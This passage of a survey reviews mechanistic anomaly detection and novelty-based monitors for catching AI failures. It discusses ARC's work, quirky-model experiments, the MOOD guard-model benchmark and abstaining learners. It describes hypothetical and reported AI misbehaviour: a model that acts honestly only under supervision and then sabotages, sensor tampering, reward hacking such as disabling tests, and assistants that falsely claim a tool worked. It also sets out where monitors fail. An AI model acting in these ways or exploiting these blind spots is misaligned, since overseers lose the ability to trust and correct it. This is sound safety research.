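With ε at 0.1 percent, a subset can leave out tampering or the dog, but not the lock. The detector therefore accepts a diamond saved by the lock and flags one that appears because of tampering, but it also flags diamonds that the dog saved.

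ARC considers such false alarms manageable and worries more that the detector will flag good solutions that are new. If nobody attempted a robbery in the trusted examples, a clever defence against one is an abnormal reason for the diamond to be safe, and the detector may flag it just as it would flag tampering. A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. When a defence works, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the same diamond, whereas when a thief tampers with both, they agree only because the thief altered each to match. A detector could check whether the usual common cause explains the agreement, which would let it accept the new defence and still flag the tampering. Whether this works depends on how explanations are defined, and ARC postponed the question until it had settled on a definition.

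### When supervision ends

The same method might catch a model that behaves well only while people are checking. ARC imagines a model that is trained to predict videos but chooses whatever outputs it expects to lead to the most paperclips. It predicts accurately during training because training would eliminate an inaccurate model. Once deployed, it deliberately gives wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. An input that looks ordinary, such as a date or news item, could trigger this by leading the model to conclude that supervision has ended.

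ARC hopes the two kinds of answer have different explanations. In training, the answers vary with the model's beliefs about the videos, while its policy of answering honestly stays fixed. After the switch, they vary with whatever helps the rebellion. A flag would let developers shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. ARC concedes that this may not be enough if even a short shutdown would be disastrous, or if people can't judge the right answer after seeing the flag.

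Developers now often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but this may become less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He considers this a reason to monitor internal activations directly.

#### A difference the model acts on

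There is a simple argument that such a monitor has something to find. Let *h*(*x*) be all the activations at one stage of a network, and let *g* be the rest of the computation, so that

output = *g*(*h*(*x*))

If two inputs produce the same activations *h*, they produce the same output. So a model that behaves differently once supervision ends must also have different activations. This doesn't apply to the CoinRun agent, which failed by behaving the same way when it should have behaved differently. Its features apparently didn't represent the coin.

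The forum post *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* quotes a related argument by ARC's founder, Paul Christiano. He argues that harmful behaviour that takes intelligence has to use parts of the model that were active in training, since gradient descent can't make a part intelligent if it never does anything. The post conjectures that an agent too far from its training to be aligned would also be too far from it to act intelligently. A commenter rejected this, pointing to goal misgeneralization, where parts that were active in training can serve a different goal elsewhere.

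The difference must exist, but it may be hard to detect. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations that follow a bell curve in every direction on trusted examples. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary input then averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. If the end of supervision shifts the activations by five standard deviations in one direction, the squared distance rises by only about 25. A threshold that flags 1 percent of trusted inputs would flag about 2 percent of the shifted ones. A detector that measured only that direction would flag nearly all of them. The shift would also stand out if trusted examples hardly varied in that direction, because the same movement would be many more standard deviations.

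### Quirky language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested simple detectors on models they had trained to answer in two different ways. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions about arithmetic, science, city populations and several other topics. Each prompt named a character. The training data gave the correct answer when the character had one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and the answer from an unreliable rule of thumb, which was sometimes right, when the character had one of 16 "Bob-like" names.

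The trusted set contained only easy questions, with four Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions, with twelve new Alice-like names and twelve new Bob-like names. Every test prompt therefore differed from the trusted set in both name and difficulty, and the detector had to flag only the prompts on which the model answered like Bob.

#### Features and scores

Johnston and colleagues used several kinds of feature. Some detectors used the model's activations, either directly or as re-described by another network. Others used attribution, which estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one component's activation were replaced by its average. The researchers also trained a classifier to separate misconceptions from true statements, and measured how much the model's answers changed when they rephrased the question.

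Two of the scores tried on the features, Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, need only the trusted examples. The local outlier factor compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. Other scores also used unlabelled test examples to look for directions in which the test examples varied more than the trusted ones. These scores suit a developer who can collect cases and investigate them later, but not one who has to stop a failure the first time it happens.

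#### Where detection worked

With trusted examples alone, the best combinations had an average AUROC of about 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. With unlabelled test examples as well, the best averages were 0.94 and 0.79. Rephrasing was no better than chance on Mistral, and the misconception classifier reached only 0.64. The averages conceal large differences between topics. This table gives the average and the best AUROC across detectors for some of them:

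| Questions | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Population of a city | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

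Problems with the training and the data explain some of the low scores. Llama never properly learned to answer like Bob on the hemisphere and science questions, so there was little to detect. The science questions were also badly unbalanced, with over 99 percent of the correct answers being "true" in the trusted set and over 99 percent being "false" in the test set. But Llama did learn Bob's behaviour on population and sentiment, and the detectors missed it.

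Using several detectors at once would not have helped much. Those based on activations mostly succeeded and failed together. For example, results for Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. Attribution gave a more independent signal, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining it with activations didn't improve detection. Detectors generally worked when Alice and Bob prompts produced clearly separate activations, as one would expect if a small shift gets lost among thousands of dimensions.

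One result does support the idea behind the vault example. When Alice and Bob give the same answer to a question, the output contains no clue to how the model reached it. The best detector on Mistral still had an AUROC of 0.926 on these questions, compared with 0.964 where the answers differ. However, the prompts contained different names and there was no text-only detector for comparison, so it is unclear how much looking inside the model added.

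#### From 0.95 to 0.87

In 2023 EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, got better results on an earlier version of the test, with an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 where the models had learned Bob's behaviour strongly. But every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so a detector could get a perfect score by recognising the name.

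When the group varied the names, its best detector that used only trusted examples averaged 0.87 on Mistral. Adding unlabelled test examples raised the best average to 0.94, but access to those examples makes the task easier than the original one. The 0.87 detector was nearly perfect on most sets of questions and did poorly on a few. A developer without labelled failures would have no direct way to know whether it would do well or poorly on their task.

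EleutherAI also tried these detectors on adversarial images. Mahalanobis distance between activations reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on an ordinary image classifier, but was no better than chance on one trained to resist such images. Johnston and colleagues likewise found detection harder on Llama, the more capable of their two language models, though two models are too few to establish a trend. They conclude that such methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but need to improve before anyone relies on them in high-stakes settings.

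### What counts as an explanation

All these detectors treat unusual activations as a sign of an unusual mechanism. ARC wants something more exact, but in 2022 it acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an explanation. It was working on a definition based on heuristic arguments, which estimate what a computation will do without proving it. It thought Redwood Research's causal scrubbing method might provide another.

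*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions instead of a written explanation. It measures how much the model's results on two inputs depend on the same parameters. If a new input has little of this overlap with any trusted example, the model probably handled it by a different mechanism. This makes "the same mechanism" measurable, but only under one chosen definition, just as similarity depends on the chosen distance measure.

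An explanation also has to take some facts as given, and *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, objects that it is unclear which ones. For example, "Obama" tends to follow "Barack" because people write that way, and nothing inside a language model explains why they do. But if an explanation can take this fact as given, perhaps it can also take as given that the model behaves well when asked to, and then the explanation would never reveal a hidden plan to deceive.

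In a 2026 reply to the post, an ARC researcher wrote that the center no longer takes any fact about the computation as given. An explanation may assume facts about the data, preferably simple ones. The "Barack Obama" pattern takes up a tiny part of a model's parameters, whereas the claim "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. That seems a good answer to the objection, although it makes explaining a network a much larger task.

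### Reasons that were already there

Even with a definition, a bad output can have a normal explanation. The paperclip model gave honest answers in training because they led to more paperclips, and it gives dishonest answers later for the same reason. A detector could tell them apart only if its explanation were detailed enough to include the model's belief that people were checking. But with a very detailed explanation, the detector might also flag every new kind of lock as an anomaly. ARC hopes that some level of detail would let the detector catch the dishonest answers without constant false alarms, but it has not shown that such a level exists.

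If harmful behaviour has to reuse mechanisms from training, as Christiano's argument about active parts suggests, developers can study those mechanisms before anything goes wrong. But a detector that checks only which parts of the network are active may find nothing new.

The same difficulty applies to the CoinRun agent, which runs past a misplaced coin for the same reason it always ran to the right, and to a coding agent that has disabled tests throughout training. The coding agent's exploit could count as abnormal if it were compared with a trusted set of runs that people had checked for cheating.

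### Mechanisms that no efficient test can separate

There may also be pairs of mechanisms that are clearly different but that nobody can tell apart in a reasonable time. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives an example from number theory. Fermat's test for whether a number *n* is prime picks a random smaller number *a* and checks whether

*a*ⁿ leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*

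Every prime passes the test whatever *a* is, but so do a few numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are the factors of 561 with 1 subtracted from each. A prime passes for a much simpler reason, but the test gives the same result for both.

There are only seven Carmichael numbers below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes, so a random number that passes the test is nearly always prime. But a search for numbers above 5 that end in 5 and pass for every *a* will find only Carmichael numbers, starting with 1,105. Sensor tampering could be similar. A predictor might treat happy people and a convincing fake the same way, while the planner's requirements favour the fake.

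Better tests separate primes from Carmichael numbers, so this is not a real counterexample. But mathematicians had Fermat's test long before they had an efficient test that rejects Carmichael numbers, and training might likewise produce a predictor without producing a way to tell its mechanisms apart. Christiano gave about a 20 percent chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms can be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

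If it is false, ARC suggests other options. Developers could add so many sensors that fooling them all is harder than protecting the diamond. They could at least make accidental tampering impossible, then look for signs that a system is trying to tamper. Or they could check that a model understands the situation well enough to "know" when it is tampering, if they can define that precisely. ARC thinks indistinguishable mechanisms would be a problem for nearly every approach to alignment, including other ways of inspecting a model's internals.

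#### Backdoors and obfuscation

Cryptography gives a more direct reason for doubt. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour planted in a model and activated by a secret trigger. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. For certain kinds of model, this holds even when the tester has all the weights.

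The proof concerns people who inspect a model before anyone has used the trigger, whereas a mechanistic anomaly detector has access to the triggered input when it arrives. In a 2022 post, ARC expects detection in the second case to be "radically easier", and recommends backdoors as a test for such detectors because developers know exactly which outputs came from the planted mechanism. The distinction is reasonable, but a detector may still fail to detect the mechanism when it operates.

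The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by the researcher Mike Winer from June 2026, considers a broader threat. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC proposes watching training and recording each new piece of structure as the network learns it, before anything can hide it. Winer thinks detectors need this to withstand a model that works against them. A developer who receives only the finished weights couldn't use the method.

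### ARC's change of priorities

In 2024 the Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* still called mechanistic anomaly detection the center's most promising way to tell mechanisms apart. By November 2025 the center had turned to a more concrete goal, described in its *Competing with sampling*. The aim is to estimate a network's average behavior from its structure, at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would in the same time. The explanations of the network's behavior don't have to make sense to people and could be as large as the network, because an algorithm would read them.

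ARC calls such an estimate mechanistic, though it has no formal definition of the word either. The main rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. Suppose a model's structure gives no reason to predict an average output other than 0, but the model outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. The estimate should include those 100 outputs and still assume an average of 0 for the rest. The rule suits a model that might behave differently once supervision ends, because good behaviour in tests is then weak evidence of later behaviour without an explanation of why it should continue.

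*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports progress toward the new goal. It describes a method that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network without running the network, and does so more accurately than sampling when the network is wide. These networks have random, untrained weights, so they contain no learned mechanisms to distinguish. Hilton compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects extending it to trained networks to be much harder.

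Mechanistic anomaly detection is now optional in ARC's plan and "mostly on the back burner", according to Winer. He believes it would cure both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked. But he says nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He can't begin to say how it would work, though he says many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, still wants to use explanations to guard against models that behave well only under supervision. In *Returning to ARC* he describes a different route, in which developers would work out why a model is accurate in training and use this to predict when it will stop being accurate, for instance because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. This requires finding explanations for trained networks at a cost not much greater than training them,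 which he thinks is less than 50 percent likely to be possible. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

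## How much novelty detection could catch

A detector's overall recall depends on what kinds of failure a system has. If failures of kind *k* make up a share *s*ₖ of all failures, and the detector flags a share *r*ₖ of that kind, then

overall recall = Σ *s*ₖ · *r*ₖ

Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of the failures that look novel and 1 percent of those that look familiar. It catches 72 percent of all failures if four in five look novel, but only 19 percent if one in five does.

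Researchers have measured recall on several kinds of failure, but nobody seems to have measured what share of deployed AI systems' failures each kind makes up. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations to measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5 models misbehaved. Their 20 categories describe what the model did, such as deceiving a user about a tool, and not whether the situation resembled its training.

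Reports of past incidents are a poor substitute. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 verifiable incidents by which part of the system failed and how people noticed. People discovered 53 percent of them only through an audit, complaint or manual review. Incident reports therefore probably exaggerate the share of failures that look unusual, since odd failures are easier to notice.

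*FailureAtlas* (2025) comes closer to the right comparison, though for an image generator. It took concepts that Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws badly and checked how often they appear in a sample of a million items from the generator's training data. Many were rare, but the generator also failed on fairly common ones, such as "badminton" and "sensor".

### A perfect detector for image classifiers

Guérin and colleagues came closest to measuring the most that novelty detection could catch. They simulated a perfect novelty detector and counted how many of a classifier's errors it would catch. The simulation was easy because they had added the novel pictures themselves. They combined each of three familiar picture collections with each of nine unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine contained categories the classifier had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three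 contained adversarial examples. They tested each combination with two network designs, for a total of 54 tests.

When the unfamiliar pictures showed new categories, the perfect detector's precision was 100 percent, because a classifier can't be right if the correct answer is not among its labels. The detector's median recall was still below 93 percent, so in at least half of these tests more than 7 percent of the errors were on familiar pictures. Recall was lower for the altered and adversarial pictures. Precision was also considerably lower, because the classifier had labelled many of the flagged pictures correctly.

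These results depend on how many novel pictures the researchers mixed in. The network that mislabels 6.3 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures gets every picture from a new category wrong. If half of the pictures are new, a perfect novelty detector catches 94 percent of the errors. It catches 64 percent if one in ten is new, and only 14 percent if one in a hundred is new. A ceiling from a test with many novel pictures may therefore be far too high for a system that rarely receives novel inputs.

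Real detectors did worse. One called Outside-the-Box, which flags activations outside the range of the training examples, caught 75 percent of errors on average, with a precision of 68 percent. Guérin and colleagues then limited the reference set to training pictures that the classifier labelled correctly. The detector caught 77 percent of errors on average, with the same average precision. The gain was small, but at least one of their networks left few pictures to remove, having mislabelled only 127 of its 50,000 training pictures. Removing known failures from the reference set could matter more for a coding agent that cheats in many of its training runs.

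Novelty scores may not be the best way to detect classifier failures. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) compared methods across a wide range of sources of error, and a simple baseline that uses the classifier's own output confidence performed best overall.

### Unforeseen failures in chatbots

Developers often monitor chatbots with a *guard model*, a classifier that reads a conversation and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. Testing one on unforeseen failures is difficult because commercial guard models have already trained on examples of most known failures. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. They call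 the benchmark MOOD.

Some of the seven kinds involve unusual prompts. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. In two kinds of tool deception, the assistant either pretends that a missing or broken tool worked, or secretly uses a tool for something the user didn't ask for. In another kind, it writes insecure code. The other three kinds combine ordinary prompts with bad replies. They are extreme flattery, attempts to control the user, and scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a hidden harmful plan.

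Feng and colleagues added novelty scores to the guard model's score:

combined score = guard score + λ · novelty score

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, and set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 1 percent of ordinary safe conversations. The novelty scores were perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance between activations. With monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, recall was as follows:

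| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
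| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that adding both scores raised average recall from 38.8 to 45.7 percent, but those averages include the familiar unsafe conversations in the top row. Average recall over the seven unforeseen kinds alone rose from 31.3 to 39.2 percent.

#### Why some failures stayed hidden

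In one example of deception about tools, a user asks for a gym playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. Each message looks ordinary, and only the mismatch between the error and the assistant's reply is wrong. Perplexity is an average over all the tokens in a conversation, so a few surprising ones hardly affect it. Perplexity is better at detecting extreme flattery, where surprising words appear throughout the reply.

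A different weakness of activations is that some failures lie close to ordinary conversations. Feng and colleagues found that a guard model's activations for ordinary conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Flattering and controlling replies also fell near this line, so the Mahalanobis distance added relatively little. The distance helped most, in relative terms, on tool deception and insecure code, which lay further from the line, but recall on them started near zero and stayed low.

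#### What the extra recall costs

To measure false alarms on harmless novelty, Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9 percent, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4 percent. Including just 20 Swahili conversations in the distance score's reference set lowered the share to 7.6 percent without changing recall on failures.

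This result is encouraging for harmless novelty that people can recognise. But someone has to check the examples before adding them, and reviewers can mistake an exploit for acceptable behaviour, as people did with the simulated claw.

Even without novelty scores, the guard model's average recall would rise from 38.8 to 44.1 percent if it could flag 2 percent of ordinary safe conversations instead of 1 percent. That nearly matches the 45.7 percent with both novelty scores. Average recall was higher still, at 51.8 percent, when Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven kinds of failure and tested them on the one left out. Some of this came from similarities between the kinds, especially the two sorts of tool deception, and recall on insecure code was still only 1.9 percent.

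However, adding novelty scores can take less compute than using a bigger guard model. In Qwen2.5, another family of language models, a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor with both scores slightly outperformed a 32-billion-parameter guard model without them. But for the largest Gemma model, adding both scores raised average recall by only 0.4 percentage points, perhaps because it was trained with unsuitable settings.

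MOOD measures recall on failures that Feng and colleagues chose for their novelty, so it provides values of *r*ₖ but not of *s*ₖ. They collected these failures or had language models write them, rather than using an optimizer to find them by searching for a high reward.

### Learners that can abstain

A detector doesn't necessarily need a measure of novelty. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved that a classifier can keep its error rate low on arbitrary test inputs, even if an adversary chooses them. The learner must be allowed to abstain, and it needs a large unlabeled batch of the test inputs before it decides where to do so.

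The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier *h*. It then looks for a rival classifier that agrees with *h* on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. It stops when no such rival disagrees with *h* on more than a fraction ε of the test batch.

The proof assumes that some classifier in the class is always right and that *h* makes no errors on the training examples. The correct classifier then agrees with *h* on all the training examples, so it is a possible rival. If *h* were still wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs, the correct classifier would disagree with it on those inputs, and the search could not have stopped. Since Rejectron never abstains on a training example, it seldom abstains on new inputs from the training distribution.

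With *n* training examples and *n* test inputs, let

ε* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*) / *n*) + 8 ln(16/δ) / *n*

Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The learner answers wrongly on at most a fraction 2ε* of inputs from the new distribution and abstains on at most a fraction ε* of inputs from the training distribution. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to specify how the two distributions differ.

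#### The errors that remain

The guarantee limits errors but doesn't remove them, even when the test inputs come from the training distribution. For classifiers that draw a flat boundary through nine features, *d* is 10. With a million examples of each kind and 99 percent confidence, ε* is about 3.4 percent, so the learner may be wrong on up to 6.8 percent of inputs. To guarantee at most one error in 100,000, it would need about 100 trillion examples of each kind. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, no learner can achieve a bound that shrinks much faster as *n* grows.

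If the best classifier in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and its rate of needless abstention will both stay below √(η/8), which is about 3.5 percent when η is 1 percent.

The method can handle errors on familiar inputs because it uses a batch of test inputs. An adversary who finds one ordinary input that the classifier gets wrong can submit it repeatedly, and a monitor that judges each input separately will accept every copy. Goldwasser and colleagues tried this with handwritten letters. They took one misread lowercase letter of each type and made 3,000 nearly identical copies, which formed half of a test set. SelectiveNet, an established method that decides when to abstain without using the test batch, had an error rate of 77 percent on this set, compared with 0.8 percent on a set where half of the letters were unfamiliar capitals.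 A simple version of the batch method could achieve low error on both sets while abstaining on few ordinary letters.

#### Where the theorem helps

The proof seems to cover goal misgeneralization but not learned reward hacks. In CoinRun, a learner that considered every goal consistent with its training would abstain when a misplaced coin meant that "go right" and "get the coin" required different actions, no matter how ordinary the level looked. But if a coding agent has earned full reward for editing tests, the intended goal is inconsistent with its training rewards. The learner would therefore not consider that goal, and the proof would no longer apply.

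*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to agents that act over many steps. The agent has recordings of an expert's actions in the training environment, and recordings from the new environment that show the situations the expert reached but not the actions it took. The agent follows one policy that fits the training recordings and stops as soon as any of a small set of rival policies would act differently. If developers can limit the total cost of a run, the guarantee doesn't weaken as runs get longer.

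With a million candidate policies, the agent needs roughly 8 million recordings of each kind before the theorem guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, that its needless stops and its excess loss (as a share of the greatest possible loss) are each at most 5 percent. The agent also needs an expert who has already acted in the new environment, and a safe way to stop.

Rejectron can also be impractically slow, because it relies on a procedure that finds the best-fitting classifier in a class. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete, efficient algorithms for this kind of learning, but only for simple classes, such as classifiers with flat boundaries.

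### The failures that survive

Suppose a system would fail 1,000 times and, as in the earlier example, four in five of those failures look novel. The detector flags 720 of the 800 novel failures and 2 of the 200 familiar ones. Of the 278 failures it misses, 198 look familiar, so the familiar share rises from 20 percent of the original failures to 71 percent of those that remain. Even a detector that caught every novel failure would leave those 198.

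The detector becomes less useful over time if developers fix whatever it flags. If the remaining failures keep recurring in the same proportions, and the detector again flags 90 percent of the novel ones and 1 percent of the familiar ones, its overall recall falls from 72 to 27 percent. The 27 percent figure is probably optimistic, because a detector that has missed a novel failure once is likely to miss it again.

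#### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 episodes and the detector has a false positive rate of 1 percent. The detector raises about 1,000 false alarms for every failure. If its recall is 72 percent, it raises nearly 1,400 false alarms for every failure it catches. A person who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 46 hours to find one failure.

Some failures are more common. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 engaged in "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns. A detector with a 1 percent false positive rate would raise about 28 false alarms for each actual case of calculator hacking.

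A language model could reduce the workload by reviewing the alarms first. If it dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms in the 100,000-episode example and kept 90 percent of the real ones, a person would read about 15 false alarms per failure caught, and overall recall would fall from 72 to 65 percent.

Williams and colleagues look for failures without relying on novelty. They replay the openings of real conversations with a model that OpenAI has not yet released, then audit its replies. A retrospective test showed that this would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. For GPT-5.4, however, they predicted 1.7 cases of it per 100,000 turns, about a twentieth of the actual rate, mainly because the replay did not reproduce real conditions closely enough.

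### A ceiling for each kind of failure

The last column of this table gives rough ceilings on recall for a detector that flags about 1 percent of its reference set. They are judgments based on the available evidence, not measurements, and they assume that training doesn't penalise flagged behaviour.

| Failure | Reference set | Limit in principle | Rough ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralization | Situations from training | Near 100% if the revealing situations never occurred in training | 40% |
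| Learned reward hack | The agent's own recent runs | Flag rate divided by the rate of hacking | 7% if one run in seven contains a hack |
| Learned reward hack | Runs that people have checked | Near 100% | 25% |
| Reward-model drift | Answers from before reinforcement learning | Near 100% | 80% |

The 40 percent ceiling for goal misgeneralization comes from MOOD, where a guard model and two novelty scores together caught 39 percent of failures that were novel by design. This ceiling is generous, because a misgeneralized goal may depend on a much smaller change than a new type of conversation. Recall might be close to 1 percent in CoinRun, where Trinh and colleagues found that novelty-based requests for help were no better than random ones, but a detector with the right features could catch nearly every misplaced coin.

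**Learned reward hacks.** The ceiling for the agent's own recent runs is 7 percent if one run in seven contains a hack, which is about how often GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in the AI Security Institute's tests.

With checked runs as the reference set, frequent hacking no longer limits recall, but the hacks still have to look different from acceptable behaviour. Most studies of this report AUROC, which can make a detector sound better than it would be at a low false positive rate. If the scores of harmless and hacked runs follow bell curves of equal width, then

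recall = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.33)

at a false positive rate of 1 percent, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a recall of 50 percent. The highest AUROC in Pan and colleagues' comparison with trusted policies, 0.889, corresponds to 27 percent, and the 0.87 for detectors using only trusted examples on one of the quirky language models corresponds to 23 percent. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so these conversions are approximate.

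**Reward-model drift.** If Miao and colleagues' detector caught nearly all the hacks that a reader can recognise from the text and almost no subtle ones, its recall would roughly equal the share of hacks that are recognisable. The 80 percent ceiling is based on a guess that four in five hacks are recognisable. If the reference set were recent answers, the lower limit for learned hacks would apply.

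The recall formula combines these ceilings into an overall limit, given each kind of failure's share of the total. If the three kinds were equally common and the developers used checked runs as the reference set for learned hacks, overall recall could reach about 48 percent. If learned hacks made up 80 percent of failures and the other two kinds 10 percent each, the limit would be 32 percent with checked runs as the reference set, or 18 percent with the agent's own recent runs.
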